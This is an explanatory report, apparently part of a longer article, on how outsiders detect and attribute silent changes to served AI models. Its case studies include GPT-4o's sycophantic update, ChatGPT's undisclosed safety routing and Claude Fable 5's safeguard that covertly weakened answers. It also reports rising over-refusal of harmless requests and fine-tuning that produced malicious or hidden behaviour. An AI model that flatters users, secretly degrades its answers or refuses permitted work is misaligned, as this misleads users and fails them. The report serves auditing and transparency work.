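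Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, and each proof is about 19 megabytes, compared with about 140 for Sable. Its guarantee is narrower, though. By default a proof covers only one token, and FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

Partial checks are much faster than full proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, then reveals only those along a path through the network and the weights involved. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and the customer's check about 12, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove an answer from Llama 2 7B. But a single check leaves most of the computation unexamined, and it also reveals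 some of the weights, which a company with a closed model may not accept.

With any of these proofs, the customer still has to trust that the committed weights belong to the advertised model. If the model is open-weight, a customer using Sable can check this directly, because Sable's commitment is a code that anyone can recompute from the published files.

These methods can show which configuration ran, but not why the provider chose it. Suppose a provider publishes an attested hash with every answer, and the hash changes. Customers would know to the minute when the switch happened. But changing a single byte changes the hash completely, so they couldn't tell whether the provider had retrained the model to refuse more requests, compressed it to save money, or corrected a typo in the system prompt.

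## What it takes to show the cause of a change

Suppose a model's answers have become a third shorter since last month, and a tester has enough samples to rule out chance. The tester has established the first of four claims, that something changed. The second is that a particular layer changed, such as the system prompt. The third is that a particular alteration to that layer, such as a new line asking for brief answers, was the proximate cause of the new behavior. The fourth concerns the provider's motive for making that alteration.

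Each claim is harder for an outsider to establish than the one before, and evidence for one doesn't establish the next. Shorter answers could result from a new system prompt, lower reasoning effort, a smaller model or further training, and another ten thousand samples of them wouldn't show which. The provider knows what it changed and why, and can disclose these facts in any order. For example, when OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave its motive but didn't say which layer it had changed.

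Chauvin and colleagues, who developed the most sensitive detection methods, make only the first claim. "We do not attempt to distinguish between the sources of change," they write about logprob tracking. Their later method, B3IT, formally tests whether a model's parameters are the same on two dates. But they also list system prompts, GPU choice and misrouted requests among the things that can alter outputs, so an alarm doesn't prove that the parameters differ.

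Researchers who find a change in behavior under the same dated model name differ in how far they go to explain it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. Facchini sent 5,400 requests on September 14, 2025, and repeated them exactly a year later. In the first round, the model recommended investing 0.30 standard deviations more in founders with French names than in those with White American names. In the second round, the gap had disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects gave a p-value of 0.005, although no single effect was significant under the strictest test.

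Facchini concludes only that the outputs returned under the model's name had changed, because they can't show whether OpenAI had replaced the model or changed how it was served. The result is consistent with OpenAI's documentation, which says that infrastructure changes can affect outputs, but no document says that such a change affected this model during that year.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) is much bolder, calling a silent model update "the only plausible explanation" for a change in its results. The researchers used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to evaluate AI agents that adapt to feedback. Their measure of coupling between evaluator and agent averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. They had checked that the protocol and model name were the same, but a new filter or altered serving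 software could also have changed the evaluator's answers. The exact zeros might even mean that the researchers' software could no longer read the answers' format.

Tests of outputs can't show why a provider changed a model. A provider might lower the default reasoning effort to save money or because users complained about slow answers, and the outputs would be the same in both cases. Evidence about the motive has to come from elsewhere, such as internal documents, public statements or the timing of the change. If answers became shorter only at the busiest hours, a shortage of computing power would be a more likely reason, though not the only possible one.

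### Holding the other layers fixed

To find the layer responsible, a tester needs two conditions that differ only in that layer. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) uses this design to study AI models as peer reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted many more papers than Opus 5.5. To check whether the instructions or the client program caused this gap, the researchers altered each while keeping the model fixed. The model version mattered more than either, since no alteration moved a model's acceptance rate by more than 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

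This design requires access to both versions. After a silent change, the old version is usually gone and only its saved answers remain. Outsiders can then make only the comparisons the provider has left possible.

A tester whose grader is an AI model should first rule out a change in the grader by having it rescore old answers. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how well this works when people have also scored the answers. In 60 runs where the grader's version changed silently, the method identified the grader as the source of the change every time. It was also right in 110 of 120 runs where the grader had been given a stricter scoring prompt.

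Outsiders can compare a chat app with the bare API to test whether a change comes from something the app adds, including its system prompt, tools, memory and filters. If only the app's answers have become shorter, the cause is probably one of these additions. This assumes that the app and the API run the same model, which a shared name doesn't guarantee. For example, since August 2026, the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chats has differed from the one in Codex.

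An app can add a lot of text to a user's question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, intercepted the requests that coding programs send. By default, Anthropic's command-line program added a 17,766-character system prompt and 30 tool descriptions to each question. Even at its most minimal setting, it added about 500 characters.

Both sides of this comparison also need testing at the same time. Huang compared answers collected through such programs with a set collected later. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model that allowed a partial check, most of the program's apparent effect came from the passage of time.

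A tester can also compare an alias with the dated snapshot it pointed to before the change. If only the alias changes, the provider has probably pointed it at a different model. If both change together, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the serving software. The overlapping backend codes that Ristea and Mavroudis collected are good evidence that GPT-4o's alias and its August 2024 snapshot share serving software. The comparison fails if the snapshot isn't fixed. If a provider replaced the snapshot's weights while the alias still pointed to it, both would change and the tester would wrongly blame the serving software.

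When several companies host the same model, a change at only one of them suggests that the cause lies with that host. In 2025, logprob tracking detected a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure but none on OpenAI's own endpoints. That points to how Azure served the model, unless Microsoft had switched to another snapshot or received an update at a different time.

Hosts can also have long-standing differences, so the tester should look for a new difference between them. *KBF* (2026), which presents a test based on obscure numerical facts, compares five routes to Claude Sonnet 4.6. IRIS, the audit based on random strings, rejected the Amazon Bedrock route because 10 of its 64 strings looked unusual. The paper counts this as a false alarm because it assumes Amazon was serving the same model.

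A comparison between hosts also can't isolate the effect of one layer if the hosts differ in several. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish copies of a model running at different declared precisions, but each copy came from a different company, so other differences might explain the result. To isolate the effect of precision, they ran 4-bit and 16-bit copies of small Qwen3 models themselves. For the 4-billion-parameter model, every random string from the 4-bit copy revealed which copy had produced it.

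Users who think a model has become worse may be sending it longer conversations. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists longer prompts, changes in what users ask, and silent updates as reasons for a shift in outputs. A tester can check whether length is the cause by sending short prompts in new conversations. If the answers are as good as last month's and only long sessions have become worse, the weights probably haven't changed. But the provider may have changed how it handles long conversations, for example by dropping early messages. The tester can look for this by replaying an old conversation, provided the saved copy includes everything the model saw, such as files and search results.

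A staged rollout gives outsiders something close to a controlled experiment, because some accounts have the update while others don't. The tester measures both groups before and after:

$$\text{effect}=(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{updated accounts}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{other accounts}}$$

If the average answer falls from 400 words to 280 in the updated accounts and from 400 to 380 in the others, the estimated effect of the rollout is a drop of 100 words (120 − 20). Anything that changed equally for both groups cancels out. The estimate covers everything in the rollout, which may include changes to several layers. It can mislead if the provider didn't choose the accounts at random. For example, if the provider started with free users in one country, something else may have changed for those users in the same week.

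Outsiders also rarely know which accounts have the update. If they sort accounts by how much their answers have shortened and then compare those same answers, they will find a difference even if there was no rollout. They have to sort the accounts with one set of answers and measure the effect with another.

A rollback gives testers a second change to observe, in the opposite direction. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and withdrew it within four days. If a tester's saved prompts got flattering answers only during those days, coincidence is unlikely. This ties the behavior to whatever the provider reverted, assuming the provider changed nothing else at the same time, but it doesn't show which part of the update was responsible.

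Without a rollback, outsiders can compare the date of a change with the provider's announcements, but a matching date is weak evidence when announcements are frequent. If a provider posts on one day in five, chosen at random, any given date has a 49% chance of falling within a day of a post. The evidence is much stronger when the content of the announcement also matches the change. Together AI's changelog, for example, named both the withdrawn model and its replacement.

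### Causes and the traces they leave

The table below lists seven possible causes and the signs of each that a user might see. "Tested" means researchers made a known change and measured its effect. The other entries are based on reasoning about how these systems work.

| Cause | Refusals and tone | Latency and token counts | Tokenizer and knowledge | Errors on rare facts | Onset and users affected |
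| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety training | More refusals (tested); perhaps a warier tone | Fewer tokens when the model refuses | Same | Little change | Sudden; everyone who gets the new weights |
| Added filter or routing | Refusals on particular topics; new tone if another model answers | Possible delays or answers cut short | Same with a filter; may differ if another model answers | Only on affected requests | Sudden; some requests or accounts |
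| Quantization | Little visible change | Usually faster; similar token counts | Same | Slightly more (tested) | Sudden; perhaps only one host |
| Distilled replacement | Either may change | Usually faster; token counts may change | Either may differ | More | Sudden; everyone sent to the new model |
| Lower reasoning effort | Little change | Faster; fewer reasoning tokens (tested) | Same | Perhaps more | Sudden; users who rely on the default |
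| Prompt change | Either can change a lot (refusals tested) | More input tokens if the count includes the prompt (tested) | Same | More if the prompt invites rough answers (tested) | Sudden; perhaps only one app |
| Serving fault | Odd or broken text | Either may rise or fall | Text may be garbled | Perhaps more | Sudden start and end; perhaps only some machines |

The evidence for safety training comes from the reverse experiment, in which researchers edited a model's weights to remove learned refusals. The evidence for prompts comes from Zhu and colleagues' tests of hidden jailbreak prompts. *KBF* reports that quantization causes only a small increase in factual errors, but that when a prompt asked one version of the open-weight model Kimi K2 for approximate answers, 20% of its answers no longer matched the reference. A tester who saw only those mismatches might conclude that a smaller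 model with less knowledge had replaced the original.

All seven causes can start suddenly, so a sudden onset does little to identify which one is responsible. It mainly helps to rule out gradual changes on the user's side as the explanation. A staged rollout can make a sudden change look gradual to anyone who averages results over many accounts.

The tokenizer is more informative, because a provider has little reason to change it unless it is changing the model. Many APIs return input token counts, which a tester can check for signs of a new tokenizer. Suppose two fixed texts used to count as 100 and 1,000 tokens. If they now count as 215 and 1,115, something has added 115 tokens to every request, which suggests a longer hidden prompt. Huang measured an addition of 115 tokens from Anthropic's command-line program. Counts of 110 and 1,100 would instead suggest a new tokenizer, because the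 increase grows with the length of the text.

### Identifying the type of change from answers alone

Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, come closest to identifying the type of change from text alone. They ask a model for a random sequence using only two words, such as "car" and "sun", and convert it into zeros and ones. They then compute 57 statistics, 31 of them from a standard suite for testing random-number generators. Like IRIS, the method relies on models' biases in producing random strings, but it makes use of how those biases depend on settings as well as weights.

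One benchmark has 237 configurations of 25 open-weight models. The configurations vary in temperature, system prompt and quantization, and a few have had their learned refusals removed. After training on about 300 sequences from each configuration, a classifier identified the right one from 32 new sequences 77% of the time, compared with 0.4% for guessing. Someone who identified an endpoint's configuration before and after a change could therefore often say what had changed.

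The classifier made most of its mistakes on system prompts and quantization, the layers that are hardest to check in other ways. It rarely confused one base model with another or got the temperature wrong. In one setting, it recognized 87% of samples from 4-bit copies but only 61% from 8-bit ones. It recognized a prompt designed to make the model harmful 86% of the time, but recognized conservative and liberal persona prompts only 57% and 55% of the time.

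A larger problem is that the classifier must be trained on examples of every configuration it might encounter. When Richardeau and colleagues left 10% of the configurations out of its training, it flagged only 41% of the samples from those configurations as unfamiliar, and only 23% of its flags were correct. In about nine cases out of ten, the best match for an unfamiliar configuration differed from it in just one attribute. A configuration with a new system prompt could therefore easily be mistaken for a known one with a different prompt or a quantized model.

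For a closed model, an outsider can collect examples with different prompts, and sometimes different temperatures, but can't make a quantized or retrained copy, so the library would lack examples of several of the causes users most often suspect. The method is much more promising for open-weight models, where a tester can create each suspected alteration and see whether it reproduces the endpoint's new behavior. Even a close match would show only that the alteration could produce the behavior, because another might match equally well.

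In some cases, no test of the text could distinguish two causes, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Softmax depends only on each logit divided by the temperature. Two tokens with logits of 2 and 1 at a temperature of 0.5 have probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do two tokens with logits of 4 and 2 at a temperature of 1. A provider that halved the temperature and one that retrained its model until every logit doubled would therefore produce text with the same distribution. Better access can sometimes solve the problem. Here, logprobs would distinguish the two causes, because they are calculated at a temperature of 1 and would change only after the retraining.

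### Weighing several observations

The table of causes gives the traces to expect from each cause, whereas a tester has to reason from traces back to causes. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying the odds between two causes, $A$ and $B$, by a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the observation $E$ would be under each cause. The following example uses illustrative numbers and assumes that one of three causes is responsible.

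| | New system prompt | Lower reasoning effort | Smaller model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability at the start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of shorter answers | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of fewer examples in the answers | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of more errors on rare facts | 10% | 20% | 80% |

The tester observes shorter answers, a loss of examples and factual errors. The odds of a new prompt against a smaller model start at 5 to 2. Shorter answers are twice as likely with a new prompt, so the odds rise to 5 to 1. If the tester counts the loss of examples as separate evidence, the odds double again to 10 to 1. The factual errors are eight times as likely with a smaller model, which brings the odds down to 10 to 8. The final probabilities are 48% for a new prompt, 14% for lower effort and 38% for a smaller model.

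This calculation counts the same evidence twice, because a shorter answer has room for fewer examples. The correct likelihood for the second observation is the chance of fewer examples *given that the answers are shorter*. If that is 95% under every cause, the second ratio is 1 and the observation adds no evidence. The final probabilities are then 31% for a new prompt, 19% for lower effort and 50% for a smaller model, so the most likely cause changes to a smaller model.

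The result also depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured for most models. The example assumes a new prompt has only a 10% chance of causing more factual errors, but the Kimi K2 result shows that some prompts do cause them. Raising that chance to 40% makes the new prompt the most likely cause again, at 65%, with the smaller model at 26%. A tester who reports a single probability without showing how it depends on such guesses is claiming too much.

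Researchers have measured how often some tests raise an alarm for different causes of change. Zhang and colleagues found that IRIS raised an alarm in 78% of trials when a different base model had replaced the original, and in 61% when only the reasoning effort had changed between minimal and high. It raised no alarms when nothing had changed. An alarm is therefore strong evidence of a change, but it raises the odds that the model was replaced, rather than that its reasoning effort changed, by a factor of only 1.3. Counting reasoning tokens would better distinguish these two causes.

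### When there is more than one cause

A provider may change several layers in the same release, and their effects don't always add up. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, replacing the Claude Code system prompt with a single line reduced the share of papers that Opus 4.6 accepted, but didn't change any of the 24 ratings from Opus 5.5. If a provider made that prompt change and switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 at once, no single percentage of the fall in acceptances could be attributed to the prompt, because the prompt accounts for part of the fall if it is changed first and none of it if the model is changed first.

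Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have undergone several changes between June and August 2026. Huang found that the model's visible thinking at the low effort setting fell from 279 characters to none. It also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about animals that it had answered before. With thinking off, the order of a question's options had about half as much effect as before, while the effect of swapping "approve" for "oppose" stayed the same to three decimal places.

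The missing thinking suggests a change in how the model decides when to reason, and the refusals suggest a new filter. But neither change would obviously explain the weaker order effect, which appeared in runs without any thinking. If Anthropic kept the weights fixed, as it promises in its documentation, the cause lies in the layers around them. Huang doesn't identify the layer responsible, and there may have been more than one. A tester who had measured only the effect of swapping the verbs would have found no change.

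Frequent testing can separate causes that take effect at different times. OpenAI could have changed GPT-4.1 any number of times in the year between Facchini's two main rounds, and might have reversed some of those changes before the second round. Hourly tests can distinguish an update on Monday from a fault on Wednesday. But if a provider releases new weights and a new system prompt at the same time, more frequent testing won't separate their effects.

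## Changes made for safety or by preference training

Three explanations are common when a model declines a question it used to answer. The model may have learned to refuse, or the provider may have added a classifier that blocks such requests or started sending them to a different model. Users tend to call all three changes "censorship" or "a safety update", although they involve different layers of the served configuration and leave different traces.

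Companies also retrain models to give answers people prefer, using ratings that often come from ordinary users. This preference training changes the model's weights, as safety training does, but it can make the model more agreeable rather than more cautious.

### Telling training, filters and routing apart

Further training usually changes answers to unrelated prompts at least slightly, and the refusals it adds tend to vary. A model might refuse a borderline request in six samples out of ten, with different wording each time.

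A filter doesn't affect unrelated prompts and typically returns a fixed message or an error code for whatever it flags. It can also cause delays. OpenAI tells users of some GPT-5.6 models when a request needs additional safety checks, and offers a faster but less capable model to those who don't want to wait.

With routing, the user still gets an answer, but from a different model. On February 12, 2026, a subscriber to OpenAI's Codex who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex found that it had become much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging, found gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 in the response's "model" field, and posted the result as *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). OpenAI's cybersecurity checks were probably the cause. In a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said that these checks were rerouting some users and that it still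 planned to add notices telling them so. Under the same policy, developers using the API could get the error code cyber_policy.

Few cases have such a log, but a tester who has only the answers can send three sets of prompts before and after the change: harmful requests, harmless requests that look like them, and requests on unrelated subjects. If the answers to the unrelated requests change too, the cause is probably training or something else that affects every request, such as the system prompt. If only the answers to the sensitive requests change, and they all become the same sentence, a filter is more likely. If the sensitive requests get full answers in an unfamiliar style, the tester can run an identity test on those answers alone. These are only indications, since training can also teach a model to refuse in stock phrases.

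### Refusal tests

The harmless lookalikes are needed because a refusal rate on its own is hard to interpret. A model that refuses everything has a perfect record on harmful requests. The benchmark in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 340 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 240 unsafe ones, some of which the researchers made by removing whatever made a safe prompt safe. Youden's J combines the two results:

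$$J=\text{share of harmful requests refused}-\text{share of harmless requests refused}$$

Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.6. If an update raises the rates to 90% and 40%, J falls to 0.5, meaning the updated model is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) report a similar change between versions of Claude Opus. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that keep the task the same but change the target, for example from a human protein to one from the tuberculosis bacterium to a bacterial toxin. They sent each request five times to each of 19 models. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were indistinguishable, but Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that the earlier versions had answered and answered none that they had refused. If flips were equally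 likely either way, all 23 would go in the same direction about once in four million tries. Opus 4.7's J fell by 65% because it refused more of the less risky requests but no more of the riskiest ones.

Weidener and colleagues attribute the Anthropic models' refusals mainly to the access path, meaning the systems around the model, rather than to the weights. They point out that 99.8% of the refusals received the same reason code, but this is weak evidence because AI judges assigned the codes and would probably give a trained safety refusal the same one. Their test of four other system prompts is more informative. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. A filter that ignores the system prompt would produce that stability, but so would a model that refuses almost everything regardless of its instructions.

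Refusal rates also rise and fall over the life of a product line. *RAW* (2026) ranks requests from real conversation logs by how risky they look. Among the riskiest tenth, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11%, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 42%, and the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 26%. Different people sent each version different requests, which may explain some of the variation.

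Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) avoid that problem in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* by sending models the same material repeatedly. Their system, AI Watchman, asks models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, so they have little reason to refuse apart from the subject. Overall refusal rates were between 1.2% and 3.9%. The system detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September.

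Dai and colleagues mention the war in Gaza and a Texas abortion bill as possible reasons, and suggest further investigation. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, because Israel or abortion is nearly always in the news. Among 52 categories tracked on several systems, a few will also jump by chance. However, Chauvin and colleagues' logprob readings from GPT-4.1 were steady for two weeks of that same August. If the Israel refusals rose during those two weeks, a filter on certain topics would explain both findings better than retraining would.

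### Why training on one subject changes answers on another

Unlike a filter for chemistry questions, training on them can also change how a model writes poetry, because the model uses the same weights for both. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes how training can have this kind of side effect on refusals. Suppose users complain that a model won't explain how to kill a frozen computer process. The provider collects thousands of harmless questions that the model wrongly refuses and trains it to answer them. The model could learn that these particular questions are fine, in which case little else would change. But every example also pushes it from refusing toward answering, so it may learn to refuse less often in general. It will then answer some harmful requests, even though the training data contained none.

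Training on ordinary harmless questions doesn't have this effect, because the model already answers them and has no refusal to unlearn. The effect depends on how far the training examples depart from the model's existing behavior. A provider that tries to fix excessive refusals therefore risks weakening the necessary ones, so testers should include harmful requests even when the provider describes an update as making the model less preachy.

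Training can also have side effects that seem unrelated to its target. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes two experiments by Betley and colleagues. Training a model to write insecure code made it give malicious answers on subjects unrelated to programming, and training it on outdated bird names made it behave as if it were living in the 19th century in other contexts too. One explanation, also given in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), is that models learn behaviors in groups that belong to a character, so training that strengthens one of the character's habits can bring out the others. This would explain why the changes are coherent, since scattered damage to the weights would more likely cause unrelated errors.

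Some side effects are easier to notice than the intended change. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) examined an open-weight Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. On ordinary prompts, its answers averaged 68.1 tokens, compared with 495.8 for the original model. A user would have noticed the short answers before asking about investments, and might well have assumed the provider was cutting costs.

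*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes respond to safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges can't score reliably. The apparent effect of fine-tuning on safety also varied with the benchmark and the judge. It is therefore worth reading a sample of the answers before reporting that a model has become dangerous.

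### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of preference training gone wrong is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within four days. OpenAI published two accounts. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback. The longer, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), is unusually frank.

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024. For each one, it trained the model on examples of ideal answers and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an extra reward signal based on ChatGPT's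 thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The two answers score equally when the ratings count for one third, so a modest change in the weighting can reverse which kind of answer the model learns to give.

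The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behavior, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI decided to rely on the evaluation and A/B test results, which it later called the wrong decision.

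The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. After seeing this behavior, OpenAI added instructions to the system prompt late on Sunday, which it says removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce future changes to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. Later in the same post, it made a weaker promise to "try to communicate" subtle changes that can meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. It also promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch,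 and planned to let volunteers test some updates early.

### What an outsider could have worked out in April

Anyone with saved answers could easily have shown that GPT-4o had changed. If it had praised a terrible business plan 20% of the time before the update and 60% after it, about 20 answers from each date would have been enough. It was harder without saved answers, because the model's name stayed the same and, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, users couldn't tell which version they had.

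Outsiders would have struggled to identify the layer responsible. Comparing ChatGPT with a dated API snapshot might have shown that only ChatGPT was affected, but ChatGPT also has its own system prompt and memory. A fix in one layer can also reduce a problem caused by another. OpenAI's edit to the system prompt on Sunday night partly compensated for a fault in the weights. A tester who saw the flattery drop sharply, and who somehow learned of the edit, could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the prompt had caused the problem.

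Outsiders could also have guessed that the thumbs-up button contributed, since people often reward agreement, but they could not check. Even OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Some users may have suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep them chatting longer, and flattering answers fit that theory as well as they fit OpenAI's account. The account is somewhat more credible because OpenAI admits in it to overruling its own testers.

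### Comparing two versions without knowing what to look for

OpenAI's evaluations missed the flattery partly because nobody had written a test for it. Black-box model diffing tries to find differences that nobody thought to test for, using only the models' answers. Kempf and colleagues compared two methods, both of which start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

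In the simpler method, another language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". The other method runs the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that model's internal activity into features people can interpret. It then finds features that are active more often for one model's answers than the other's.

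A hypothesis that fits the original answers may just be a coincidence, so the researchers checked each one on 500 new prompts. An AI judge decided whether the behavior was stronger in one answer of each pair and, if so, in which. Out of $n$ pairs, let $m$ be the number where it was stronger in one answer and $c$ the number where that answer came from the predicted model. Then

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{m}{n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{m}$$

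For the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts). A single score combining accuracy and frequency could have made this rare but reliable difference look the same as a common but nearly useless one.

The researchers also compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Both methods found differences that Google had not documented. The stable version was more conversational, and the preview used more structure. A direct count confirmed the difference in structure. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and equations appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the simpler one described differences in more useful terms, such as more tables rather than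 more of the "|" and "-" characters used to draw them.

Researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither method detected this assumption, and few of the WildChat prompts could have revealed it. The methods found only side effects, including shorter answers and occasional broken output. Kempf and colleagues say the methods need more testing before anyone relies on them alone for a safety audit.

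To diff a silent change, a researcher must have saved the old version's answers before the change, along with the exact prompts and settings. It would also help to save two sets of answers from the old version and compare them, to see how many differences the method finds when the model hasn't changed. Even without thinking to test for sycophancy, a researcher who had done this in early April 2025 might well have found GPT-4o's new habit of praising people.

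### Safety routing in ChatGPT

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where a user showed signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. In late September, users noticed that ChatGPT was also sending messages with no sign of distress to another model.

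Some of the evidence came from data that ChatGPT sends to the user's own browser or app. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges and found that some of the replies carried the label gpt-5-chat-safety, a model that OpenAI had not documented. Two of the requests were nearly a matched pair. "Distil that last reply for me" went to the normal GPT-5. "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. (Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot.)

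The labels are good evidence that ChatGPT switched models, but Lex's explanation of what triggered the switch is less certain. The second message added both praise and a name, so we can't tell which of them mattered, and the earlier conversation may also have affected the routing. Lex calls the evidence "irrefutable", but the exchanges came from one user, and the messages were meant for GPT-5's automatic mode, in which some switching was normal. Lex also calls the router undisclosed, but OpenAI had disclosed a narrower version of the policy four weeks earlier.

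Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI was testing a router for "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reposted in Willison, 2025). That category is much broader than acute distress. The router chose a model for each message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. Users objected that they shouldn't have to ask. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT didn't notify users when it switched models, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted a user who called the model menu "basically UI theater". Subscribers couldn't turn the routing off.

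OpenAI later made the switches visible with a "Used GPT-5" note that sometimes appeared under rerouted replies. Users who saw the note no longer needed to search their browser data for a model label. The forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* quotes OpenAI's explanation of the note.

The same month, OpenAI also retrained its default model for these conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the new GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. This made changes even harder to trace, because if the router was sending distressed GPT-4o users to GPT-5, the answers they received could have changed that month without any change to GPT-4o or to the router.

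OpenAI has since added safety summaries, which are short notes about signs of serious risk in a user's earlier conversations. ChatGPT can take these notes into account in later conversations, so two accounts can get different answers to the same prompt because of something one user wrote last week. Testers should use new accounts, or at least accounts without such a history.

### Hidden weakening in Claude Fable 5

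Filters and routers leave traces because the user gets a refusal or another model's answer. In June 2026 Anthropic tried a safeguard designed to leave no visible trace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, described the safeguard. Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but Willison (2026) quoted the original at length on June 10.

The safeguard applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would visibly hand over to another model for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but for AI development it would keep answering less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic said it could do this by modifying the prompt, applying steering vectors (patterns added to the model's internal activity to push its behavior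 in some direction), or using a small fine-tuned add-on. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic added the restriction because Fable 5 might help other companies build powerful AI faster, perhaps without adequate safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical barrier would also work against people who ignored the terms. Two days later, Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement that Willison reposted. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. An invisible one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

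Critics objected most strongly to the concealment. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but called hiding it a serious mistake. The concealment also undermined the claim about false positives, because a researcher whose harmless request triggered the safeguard would have received a poor answer and had no reason to complain.

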